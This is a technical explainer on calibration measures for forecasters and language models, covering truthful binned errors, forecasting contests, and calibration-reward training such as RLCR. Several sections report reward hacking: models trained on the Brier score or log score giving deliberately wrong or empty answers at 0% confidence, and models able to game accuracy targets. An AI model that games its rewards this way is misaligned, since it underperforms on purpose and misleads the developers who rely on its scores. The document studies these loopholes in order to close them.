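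The area and 1 minus the Brier score differ unless half the answers are right, because the oracle's reward otherwise changes with the threshold. If 80% of answers are right, thresholds near 100% get four times the weight of those near 0%. An estimator that always says 80% then has an area of about 0.80, while 1 minus its Brier score is 0.84. Because the weights depend on the model's accuracy, the area is easiest to interpret when all the estimators are tested on the same answers.

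EURO also gives a separate result for each level of risk. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models' own probabilities scored 0.90 at thresholds below one third and the best estimator based on internal activations scored 0.91, a difference that a user with low stakes would hardly notice. At thresholds above two thirds, the models' own probabilities scored 0.54 and the activation-based estimator scored 0.80.

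Results at a single threshold can mislead, though. At a threshold of 90% in the artificial test, the constant and the 75%/25% estimator both reject every answer and score 0.9. At 50%, the constant scores 0.5 and the other estimator 1.

In tests on tool calls, an estimator that always reported the training set's accuracy had a smooth ECE of 0.001, compared with 0.05 for an activation-based estimator. But its area under EURO was lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.87 for the activation-based estimator.

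### Contests with one winner

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster tries to get the best expected score on events it can't choose or influence. A system scored on its own answers may be able to choose an event that is easier to predict by changing its answer. In a contest, forecasters try to finish first rather than get the best expected score, because a good score in second place may be worth nothing.

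*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest and the better Brier score wins, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18.

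Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, runs an annual contest to forecast American college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. A developer who wants first place on a leaderboard has the same reason to exaggerate probabilities, even if the leaderboard uses a proper score.

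Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting the strictly best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so at least two different reports must lead to the same result.

They propose drawing the winner by lottery, with odds that depend on the scores. With two forecasters and one event, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, which then rises or falls by half the difference between their Brier scores. By her own estimate, the first forecaster in the example has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. She no longer gains by exaggerating, but the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than with a coin flip.

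With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%. If A and B competed over the 1,000 cases, A would win each lottery with an average probability of about 54% and would win the contest more than 99% of the time. Honesty is strictly best only if contestants believe that the events are independent, so that learning one outcome would not change their forecasts of the others. Questions that all depend on one election would violate this condition.

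Exaggeration doesn't always hurt an organiser who only wants a good combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. But they argue that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports.

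## Calibration errors that are lowest on average for the truth

The Brier score rewards honest reports, but it doesn't measure calibration because it penalises forecasters for uncertainty they can't remove. The usual calibration errors do measure it, but a forecaster can lower them by hiding information. Hartline and colleagues show that a small change to the usual formula avoids both problems in the batch setting.

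### Why dividing by bin size rewards pooling

If the reports are honest, the sum of report minus outcome over the cases in one bin is zero on average, but it varies by chance. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent outcomes add. The expected square of the sum is therefore the total of p(1 − p) over the cases in the bin.

Forecaster A from the earlier example reports the true probability in all 1,000 cases. The bin at 45% holds about 100 cases, so the expected square of its net error is 100 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 24.75. The expected squares for all ten bins add up to 167.5. The total would be the same with five wider bins or a single bin, because each case adds its own p(1 − p) whichever bin it is in.

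The squared version of the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition, lacks this property. Weighting each bin's squared average gap by its share of the cases amounts to dividing the square of the bin's summed gaps by the number of cases in it. Each bin of honest reports therefore adds about the same amount on average, however few cases it holds, so the expected total grows with the number of bins. This is why chance added 0.0017 to the calibration term of Forecaster A, who fills ten bins, but only 0.00025 to that of Forecaster B, who always says 50%.

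Hartline and colleagues leave out the division:

1. Sort the cases into bins by any rule that uses the reports but not the outcomes.
2. Add up report minus outcome in each bin, and square the sum.
3. Add the squares and divide by T², where T is the number of cases.

They call the result an unnormalised binned squared error. The rule can use any number of bins. It can also choose them at random, and the evaluator then averages the error over the choices.

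### What a false report costs

The sum in a bin has two parts. One is the total of report minus true probability, which the forecaster controls. The other is the total of true probability minus outcome, which is pure chance and averages zero. The expected square of the whole is the square of the first part plus the variance of the second. Adding up the bins gives

expected error = (1/T²) × Σ over bins (Σ (report − p))² + (1/T²) × Σ p(1 − p)

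The last term covers every case and contains no reports, so no report can change it. The other term is never negative, and honest reports make it zero. A forecaster can still choose its bins by changing its reports, but this can't lower its expected error below that of the truth.

The error is also complete, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, so a calibrated forecaster's expected error is at most 1/(4T). Soundness depends on the bins. With only one bin, a forecaster that reports 90% when it believes 10%, and 10% when it believes 90%, does as well as an honest one if the two kinds of case are equally common.

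### The averaged two-bin error

The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) splits the reported probabilities at a cut-off, computes the unnormalised error for the two sides, and averages the result over all cut-offs from 0 to 100%. Hartline and colleagues prove that it is truthful, complete and sound.

Suppose a forecaster reports 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% for four events, and only the second and fourth happen. Report minus outcome is then 0.2, −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1.

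| Cut-off between | Share of cut-offs | Sum below | Sum above | Squares added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 40% and 70% | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 70% and 90% | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 90% and 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Weighting the last column by the share of cut-offs gives 0.196, and dividing by 4² gives an ATB of 0.012. Most of it comes from the middle cut-offs, which separate the event that was forecast at 40% and happened from the one that was forecast at 70% and didn't.

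A computer does the same thing for a large test set. It sorts the reports, keeps a running total from each end, and weights each pair of squares by the distance between neighbouring reports. Sorting is the slowest step, so the time grows as T log T. Rounding the reports first makes the time proportional to T, and the error this adds is too small to matter for testing calibration. The smooth calibration error takes more computation. When Błasiok and colleagues compared several measures on 10,000 cases, it was the only one that required solving a linear program.

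ATB is a squared quantity, so its square root is easier to compare with other measures. A forecaster that always predicts 60% for events that happen half the time has an ATB of 0.01 in a large sample, and the square root is its actual error, 0.1. Hartline and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error is at most about 2.1 times the square root of ATB and at least a sixth of ATB. These limits are wide, so an ATB of 0.01 is compatible with a smooth calibration error from 0.002 to 0.21.

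ATB is also continuous. If the reports change by an average of d, it changes by at most 6d.

### Equal-size bins

Another truthful measure in the same paper is closer to the usual ECE. The evaluator sorts the cases by report, breaks ties at random, and cuts the list into k bins of equal size. Dividing by bin size doesn't affect truthfulness here, because it multiplies every forecaster's error by the same number. Hartline and colleagues suggest setting k to the cube root of the number of cases, which gives ten bins for 1,000 cases.

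As k grows, the evaluator should also multiply the total by k. Without this factor, a forecaster that is 10 points too high in every bin would have an error of about 0.01/k, which shrinks towards zero as bins are added, so the measure would not be sound. The factor doesn't affect truthfulness or rankings within one test. The figures below omit it so the two measures are easier to compare.

### The two forecasters once more

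When forecasters are calibrated and cases are drawn at random, the expected value of both measures is the expected Brier score divided by the number of cases. This gives 0.1675/1,000, or about 0.00017, for A and 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025, for B. The truthful forecaster, A, therefore has the lower expected calibration error.

The table adds three miscalibrated forecasters. The last one is the misleading rain forecaster from earlier.

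| Forecaster, 1,000 cases | ATB | Ten equal-size bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true probabilities | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 0.168 |
| B, always 50% | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.250 |
| Always 53%, base rate 50% | 0.00115 | 0.00034 | 0.251 |
| A with 2 points added to every report | 0.00044 | 0.00021 | 0.168 |
| 49.9% before rain, 50.1% before dry days | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.251 |

The constant 53% had a slightly lower expected ECE than A. Under either truthful measure, it does worse than both A and B.

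A truthful calibration measure can still score an informative forecaster worse than an uninformative one. Adding 2 points to each of A's reports hardly affects the Brier score, but it raises A's expected ATB above B's, because the bias term stays the same as the test grows while the variance term shrinks in proportion to 1/T. ATB therefore mostly reflects the same things as the Brier score when there are few cases. As the number of cases grows, it comes to reflect mostly miscalibration, and even a small bias outweighs the advantage of being informative. A calibration measure is supposed to reflect miscalibration, but this makes ATB a poor choice for picking the most useful of several imperfect models.

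The last row shows a weakness that ATB shares with the smooth measures. Only cut-offs between 49.9% and 50.1% reveal the problem, a tiny share of all cut-offs. Equal-size bins detect it easily, but the measure is then no longer continuous, because an arbitrarily small change to the reports can reorder the cases.

### One test is noisy

These figures are averages over many tests, and a single test can easily reverse the order of A and B. B's reports are always on the same side of the cut-off, so its ATB is the square of the difference between 50% and the observed frequency, which is often close to zero by luck. In a simple normal approximation, B scores better than A in nearly half of all tests with 1,000 cases.

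B's chance of winning stays about the same even with a million cases, because both forecasters' errors and the noise in those errors shrink in proportion to 1/T. The Brier score, by contrast, separates A from B more clearly as the data grow.

Equal-size bins are less noisy because they add up several squares instead of using only one. By the same kind of approximation, B scores better in about 28% of tests with 1,000 cases and ten bins, and in about 3% of tests with a million cases and 100 bins.

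An evaluator can reduce the noise in ATB by splitting the test set at random into small groups, computing ATB for each, and averaging the results. The average is still truthful. With 100 groups of ten cases, B would seldom beat A. But an honest forecaster's error then no longer approaches zero as the test set grows, unless the groups grow too. With one case per group, ATB is the squared error, and the average is the Brier score.

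The noise is less of a problem when deciding whether one forecaster is calibrated. Hartline and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecaster's ATB is at most 1/T in at least three quarters of tests. A calibrated forecaster who always predicts 50% exceeds 1/T only when the outcomes deviate from expectation by more than two standard deviations, which happens about 5% of the time. Forecasters whose distance to calibration is above some multiple of 1/√T have an ATB above 2/T in at least three quarters of tests.

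For a forecaster that always predicts 53%, ATB is above 1/T a little less than half the time with 1,000 cases and almost always with 10,000. Estimating the long-run value of ATB to within ε takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² for any forecaster.

### When hiding information costs nothing

A's advantage over B depends on the evaluator drawing the cases at random. In a random sample, the average true probability is rarely exactly 50%, and B's expected error is higher than A's by the variance of that average, 0.0825/1,000. If the test always contains exactly 100 cases at each of A's ten values, this variance is zero and both forecasters have an expected ATB of 0.00017.

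Hartline and colleagues give a smaller example of such a tie, using the same two events, with true probabilities of 25% and 75%, that were used earlier to show the flaw in the smooth calibration error. An honest forecaster and one that says 50% for both have the same expected ATB, 0.094. The constant forecaster's ATB is zero if exactly one event happens, which has a 62.5% chance, and 0.25 otherwise. The honest forecaster's ATB is never zero, but it is lower than the constant forecaster's when both events happen or neither does.

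For a fixed list of cases, ATB guarantees only that lying doesn't lower the expected error. When an evaluator draws the cases at random, Hartline and colleagues prove the stronger result that only the true probabilities have the lowest expected error. Equal-size bins distinguish A from B even with the fixed mix, because random tie-breaking scatters B's cases over ten bins whose average true probabilities differ, which raises B's expected error to 0.00024.

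### Many classes

Lu and colleagues extend the method to classifiers with any number of labels. Each report is a list of probabilities, and each outcome is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In each bin, the evaluator sums the differences for each label, squares each sum and adds the squares. The same identity and proof still hold. For a photograph with true probabilities of 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for fox, the part that no report can change is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.54.

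Bins for whole lists of probabilities are hard to fill when there are 100 labels. Lu and colleagues therefore also define a classwise version, which computes the yes/no error separately for each label and averages the results. This average is truthful because the error for each label is truthful. The version for the top answer alone needs a small correction, because the classifier chooses which answer the evaluator scores.

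They also prove that under any truthful batch measure, a calibrated forecaster that is more informative, in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, never has a higher expected error than a less informative one. For example, A is more informative than B, so B's report adds nothing once A's is known. Because A is calibrated, the probability of the event given both reports equals A's report. A is therefore reporting the true probability, and B is giving some other report, so a truthful measure can't give A a higher expected error. The same argument shows that replacing each report with the event's true frequency when that report is given never raises the expected error.

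The unnormalised errors also rank pairs of calibrated forecasters that informativeness can't rank, such as the earlier pair in which one says 0% or 56% and the other says 40% or 60%. They give the same ranking as the Brier score, where lower is better and the first forecaster gets 0.222 and the second 0.240.

For forecasters that are only roughly calibrated, Lu and colleagues guarantee the ranking if the better one's remaining bias is smaller than its advantage after recalibration. They warn that language models may fail this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, since their reported probabilities can be far from calibrated. The version of A with 2 points added shows that even a small bias can violate the condition.

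### The experiment with 5 and 2,000 bins

Lu and colleagues tested their measures on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. They trained one compact image classifier 40 times, on between 2.5% and 100% of the 50,000 training images, and saved versions throughout each run. They recalibrated every version by temperature scaling on 5,000 images and measured its errors on another 5,000. The table gives the rank correlation between each calibration error and the share of images the version got wrong. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and a negative value means more accurate versions tend to look worse calibrated.

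| Calibration error | 5 bins | 20 bins | 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ECE, top answer | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Truthful error, top answer | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Truthful error, classwise | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The first row shows the reversal mentioned earlier. With 2,000 bins for 5,000 images, many bins hold only a few images, so the gap in each is close to the difference between the confidence and a single right or wrong answer. The ECE then mostly tracks accuracy. With 5 bins, more of the errors cancel, and versions with less informative confidence can look better.

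The truthful errors never reverse, but only the classwise error is stable. The correlation for the top answer falls from almost 1 to 0.27, which would be little help to a developer choosing a version. The classwise error averages 100 separate errors, which probably removes much of the noise that affects a single squared sum.

The reversal also depends on comparing versions of the same model. When Lu and colleagues compared nine architectures, the usual ECE had a correlation of 0.60 even with 5 bins, compared with 0.75 for the truthful error on the top answer and 0.87 for the classwise version. Differences between architectures are presumably larger, and so less easily obscured by noise and pooling.

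Agreement with accuracy is an odd standard for a calibration measure, because a measure that ignored calibration and counted mistakes would score a perfect 1. The experiment supports the theory in the case it covers, where all the versions are nearly calibrated and a truthful error should follow predictive quality. It doesn't show how well these errors detect miscalibration.

### What happens when outcomes depend on each other

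The proof requires every report to come before any outcome, because Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in the sequential setting. It also requires independent outcomes. If outcomes are dependent, the variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of cases in the bin, so the total depends on which cases share a bin. A forecaster can then gain by changing its reports to move cases between bins.

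When outcomes tend to differ from one another, a forecaster can lower its ATB by pooling questions, that is, by giving them all the same probability. In the papal election that Paleka and colleagues imagine, only one of the 100 questions can resolve to yes, so a forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% has an ATB of exactly zero, whoever wins. Suppose five favourites each have a 10% chance and the others share the remaining 50%. A forecaster that reports these true probabilities always has a small positive ATB, so it always scores worse than the one that reports 1% for everyone. With five equal-size bins, the true probabilities would still score better here, by 0.00006 to 0.00008, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

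When outcomes tend to agree, a forecaster can lower its ATB by inventing differences between questions. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election, with equal chances that all resolve to yes or all resolve to no. An honest forecaster says 50% for each and gets an ATB of 0.25 whichever way the election goes. Another forecaster says 25% for an arbitrary half of the questions and 75% for the rest, and gets an ATB of 0.20 in either case. Its ATB is lower because some cut-offs now separate the two halves, and the squares of the two smaller sums add up to less than the square of one large sum.

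Real test sets are usually less extreme, but dependence is common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that many benchmarks generate their prompts from a modest number of templates, so the responses within a template family are correlated. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

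With that much dependence, B's expected ATB rises from 0.00025 to 0.00085, even though B is still calibrated. The chance that its ATB exceeds the 1/T threshold rises from about 5% to almost 30%. An evaluator who assumed independence would often conclude that B is miscalibrated.

If the families are known, the evaluator can check the assumption that outcomes are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction that multiplies the deviations of each pair of questions in the same cluster, such as questions about one passage, and adds the products to the variance. The evaluator can compute the same products by treating each family as a cluster and using report minus outcome as the deviation. A large total would suggest that the assumption fails, although miscalibration shared by a whole family could also produce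 one.

Drawing one question at random from each family restores the guarantee if the families are independent of one another. The evaluator can average ATB over many such draws, because none of them rewards the forecaster for misreporting its probabilities. But the number of families limits the precision. A thousand prompts from 40 templates would count as 40 cases, and the questions about the papal election would count as one case.

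## When the system picks the answer it is scored on

### A perfect score for wrong answers

The truthful errors described so far assume that the forecaster can't affect the event, as in weather forecasting. But a language model that states its confidence in its own answer also chooses the answer. If it replies "Unknown" to every question and states 0%, none of its answers are right, as forecast, so its expected calibration error (ECE), Brier score and averaged two-bin error are all zero.

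A model can exploit this loophole even when it reports its confidence honestly. If it states its true chance p of being right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.24, one with a 10% chance has 0.09, and one the model knows is wrong has 0. So unless the model is completely certain of its best answer, it can improve its expected score by giving an answer it knows is wrong instead. The Brier score is still proper, because honest confidence gives the best expected score for any given answer, but an answer the model knows is wrong scores as well as one it knows is right.

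In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model with 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. The model began giving empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Its accuracy, ECE and Brier score all fell to zero.

### The correction for top answers

An image classifier can similarly change the answer it is scored on by changing which label gets the highest probability. Lu and colleagues show that this can lower its expected error even under a measure that is truthful for yes/no predictions. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and every photograph in a test of n photographs has a 50% chance of showing a cat, 40% a dog and 10% a fox. An honest classifier answers "cat" with a probability of 50%, and its expected error is 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.25/n. If it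 instead reports 10% for every label and the software breaks ties in favour of "fox", its top answer is right 10% of the time, which matches the reported probability. The expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9/n, or 0.09/n.

Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding the share of wrong top answers, divided by n. The honest classifier's expected error becomes (0.25 + 0.5)/n, or 0.75/n, and the other's (0.09 + 0.9)/n, or 0.99/n. In general, a top answer with probability q contributes q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q², which is lowest when the classifier picks the most likely label. The correction never exceeds 1/n, so it shrinks to zero as the test grows, and the measure remains complete and sound.

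This correction is too small to make the measure a substitute for accuracy. Suppose a system always states 92% and is right on 90% of 10,000 questions. With all its reports in one bin, its expected corrected error is about 0.0004, almost all of it from being overconfident by two percentage points. A system that states 0% and gets every question wrong has an error of only 0.0001.

### Why training on correctness produces overconfidence

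Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing never scores lower than answering "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) criticises accuracy-based evaluations for the same reason, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* extends the criticism to standard training. The 0-or-1 reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing in the training corrects a model that always states 100%.

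When a model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, rewarding it for choosing the right one distorts those probabilities directly. Suppose A is the right option in 60% of similar cases and B in 40%. A model that chooses A and B at those rates is right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time, while one that always chooses A is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%. As a remedy, *SanSi* (2026) describes subtracting the probability the model gave its chosen option from the reward. The training updates then reduce the Brier score on average. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the right options are known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum with less noise.

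Damani and colleagues' results show this overconfidence. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, their model had an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy was 53.9% and its ECE was 0.46. In both cases the ECE equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that always stated 100% confidence.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the squared confidence error from the reward for correctness:

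reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at confidence c therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward for an answer with probability p and honest confidence is

p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true probability. For a single question, Lu and colleagues' corrected error is 1 minus this reward.

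The log score doesn't work in the same way. A right answer would earn 1 + ln c and a wrong one ln(1 − c), so an honest model would expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores ln 1, or 0, so the model gains 0.19 by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the break-even point, below which a deliberately wrong answer scores better, at 64.8%. Doubling the squared penalty in RLCR also rewards deliberately wrong answers, with a break-even point of 50%.

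| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Squared penalty doubled | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues prove a test for any such proper reward. At confidence close to zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR only just passes, because both earn 0. The doubled penalty fails because a right answer at 0% earns −1, and the log score fails because the loss on a right answer has no limit as confidence approaches zero. A developer can use the log score safely by multiplying it by about 0.19 and keeping confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

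### Deliberate errors in practice

The loophole arises in practice. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
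| RLCR, squared penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is the pattern to expect if the model stops attempting the questions it is least likely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This reply doesn't mislead readers, but it replaces answers that would sometimes have been right.

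An incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always produce this behaviour. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the doubled penalty and the log score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA questions, they lowered it by a percentage point or less. Damani and colleagues also trained a larger model on HotpotQA with correctness plus the log score, and accuracy did not collapse but stood at 59.5%. They did see a collapse in an artificial task, where the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. With the log score, it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, although the prompt had explicitly offered that choice. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training with correctness plus the log score frequently led to very low confidence and refusals to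 answer.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs. The researchers removed one from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would have little chance of answering some questions. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model, with ordinary training, and with ordinary training plus a second model that estimates confidence. "Ranking" is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

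| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Ranking | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ordinary, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 66% | 53.9% | 0.24 | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by less than one point. A model that always stated its average accuracy could also have a very low ECE, but its Brier score would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. This difference and the better ranking show that the confidence had become somewhat informative. On the other question sets, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

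Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The benefit was smaller with Qwen3-8B, for which RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A version that first fine-tuned the model on written analyses of uncertainty did slightly better, but its accuracy on unrelated questions dropped to 43.8%, from 50.9% for plain RLCR. This version often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from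 a habit it had picked up in mathematics training, not from deliberate failure.

### The cost in accuracy

Under RLCR, the best possible policy loses no accuracy, but training may not reach that policy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 59.5% of mathematics questions correctly after ordinary training and 52.1% after RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was about two percentage points lower with RLCR. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that updates that improve accuracy can conflict with updates that reduce calibration error.

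Their solution is to apply the reward for correctness to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the words that state the confidence. This also closes the loophole, because rewarding low calibration error no longer makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation* uses such a separation and got good results even with the log score. Damani and colleagues tried a simpler version on a model that had already finished ordinary training. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0% and its ECE fell to 0.08, but its ranking score was only 53%.

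Lee and Lee instead ask the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They penalise a gap between the two when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The Llama model recovered to 56.7% accuracy, and calibration on unfamiliar questions improved. But the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer. Pushing confidence down helps an overconfident model, but it would make a calibrated one underconfident.

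### When confidence barely changes

Several attempts to train with these rewards left stated confidence almost constant. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run of 437 training steps on Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. Average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The method was only lightly tuned, so the run shows that calibration can be hard to obtain with this reward but doesn't rule it out. Fine-tuning the same model on confidence derived from its internal activations gave an ECE of 0.031.

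This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that a model rarely learns from confidence values it rarely states. They add that a model that states 90% in almost every response is under only weak pressure to move away from that value, even if it is far too high.

Two other methods change the reward to encourage more varied confidence. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses a threshold to guide the calibration reward and reports that the threshold kept confidence from collapsing. Adding only another accuracy reward to RLCR slightly worsened its calibration. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares responses to different questions and rewards the model for answering more of them at a given level of risk and for greater diversity. Removing the squared confidence term did little harm and sometimes helped. Diversity alone would be a poor goal because random confidence values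 are also diverse.

### Letting the model abstain

Developers can also let a model decline to answer. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, then by the earlier threshold formula, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 75%. A deliberately wrong answer always scores worse than abstaining, which closes the loophole as long as the checker detects abstentions.

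*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that evaluators state a confidence target t in the instructions for widely used benchmarks. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, the best policy is to answer exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The right penalty depends on the harm an error would cause, which varies by application, but stating the target at least informs the model of the trade-off the evaluator has chosen.

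Averaging abstention rewards over all targets gives RLCR's rewards, up to a constant factor. After rescaling, a right answer under target t earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If a model with confidence c answers whenever t is below c, its average reward over all targets from 0 to 1 is c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives RLCR's rewards, 1 − (1 − c)² and −c². He, He and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Tan and colleagues show that every reward without the loophole is a weighted version of the same average, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

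A model trained with a single fixed penalty learns much less about confidence, because its best choice depends only on whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. They also warn that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop practising them. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a squared confidence penalty with an adaptive reward for abstaining. The size of such a reward affects when a model should answer. If RLCR gave a reward of 0.25 for abstaining, an honest model with probability p of being right would gain from answering only when p was above 50%, because its expected reward for answering is p².

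### Training a model to follow a target

Stating a penalty in the prompt is not enough, since the models in the test described earlier hardly ever abstained even when the penalty for an error was 100 points. He et al. explain why an earlier attempt to train a model on varying targets also failed. The usual training method compares several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half wrong, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The division removes information about the target unless the group also includes an abstention.

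He and colleagues leave out the division. Penalties near a target of 100% then become enormous, so the researchers gradually shrink the rewards at high targets during training. This scaling doesn't affect when answering is better than abstaining. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. On a score that counts both errors and missed answers, RLCR beat their method at this size, with the same thresholds applied to RLCR's stated confidence. At 30 billion parameters, their method scored higher, at 0.261 against 0.236.

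Checking only whether accuracy reaches the target would create a new incentive to game the test. Suppose the target, t, is 80%, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on 80 questions and a 30% chance on 20 others. If it answers all 100, it gets about 82 right and meets the target, even though it should have abstained on the 20. It could also meet the target by answering only a few easy questions. The score from He and colleagues discourages both, because each answer earns 1 − t if right and loses t if wrong. Each of the 20 guesses would lower the total by 0.5 on average.

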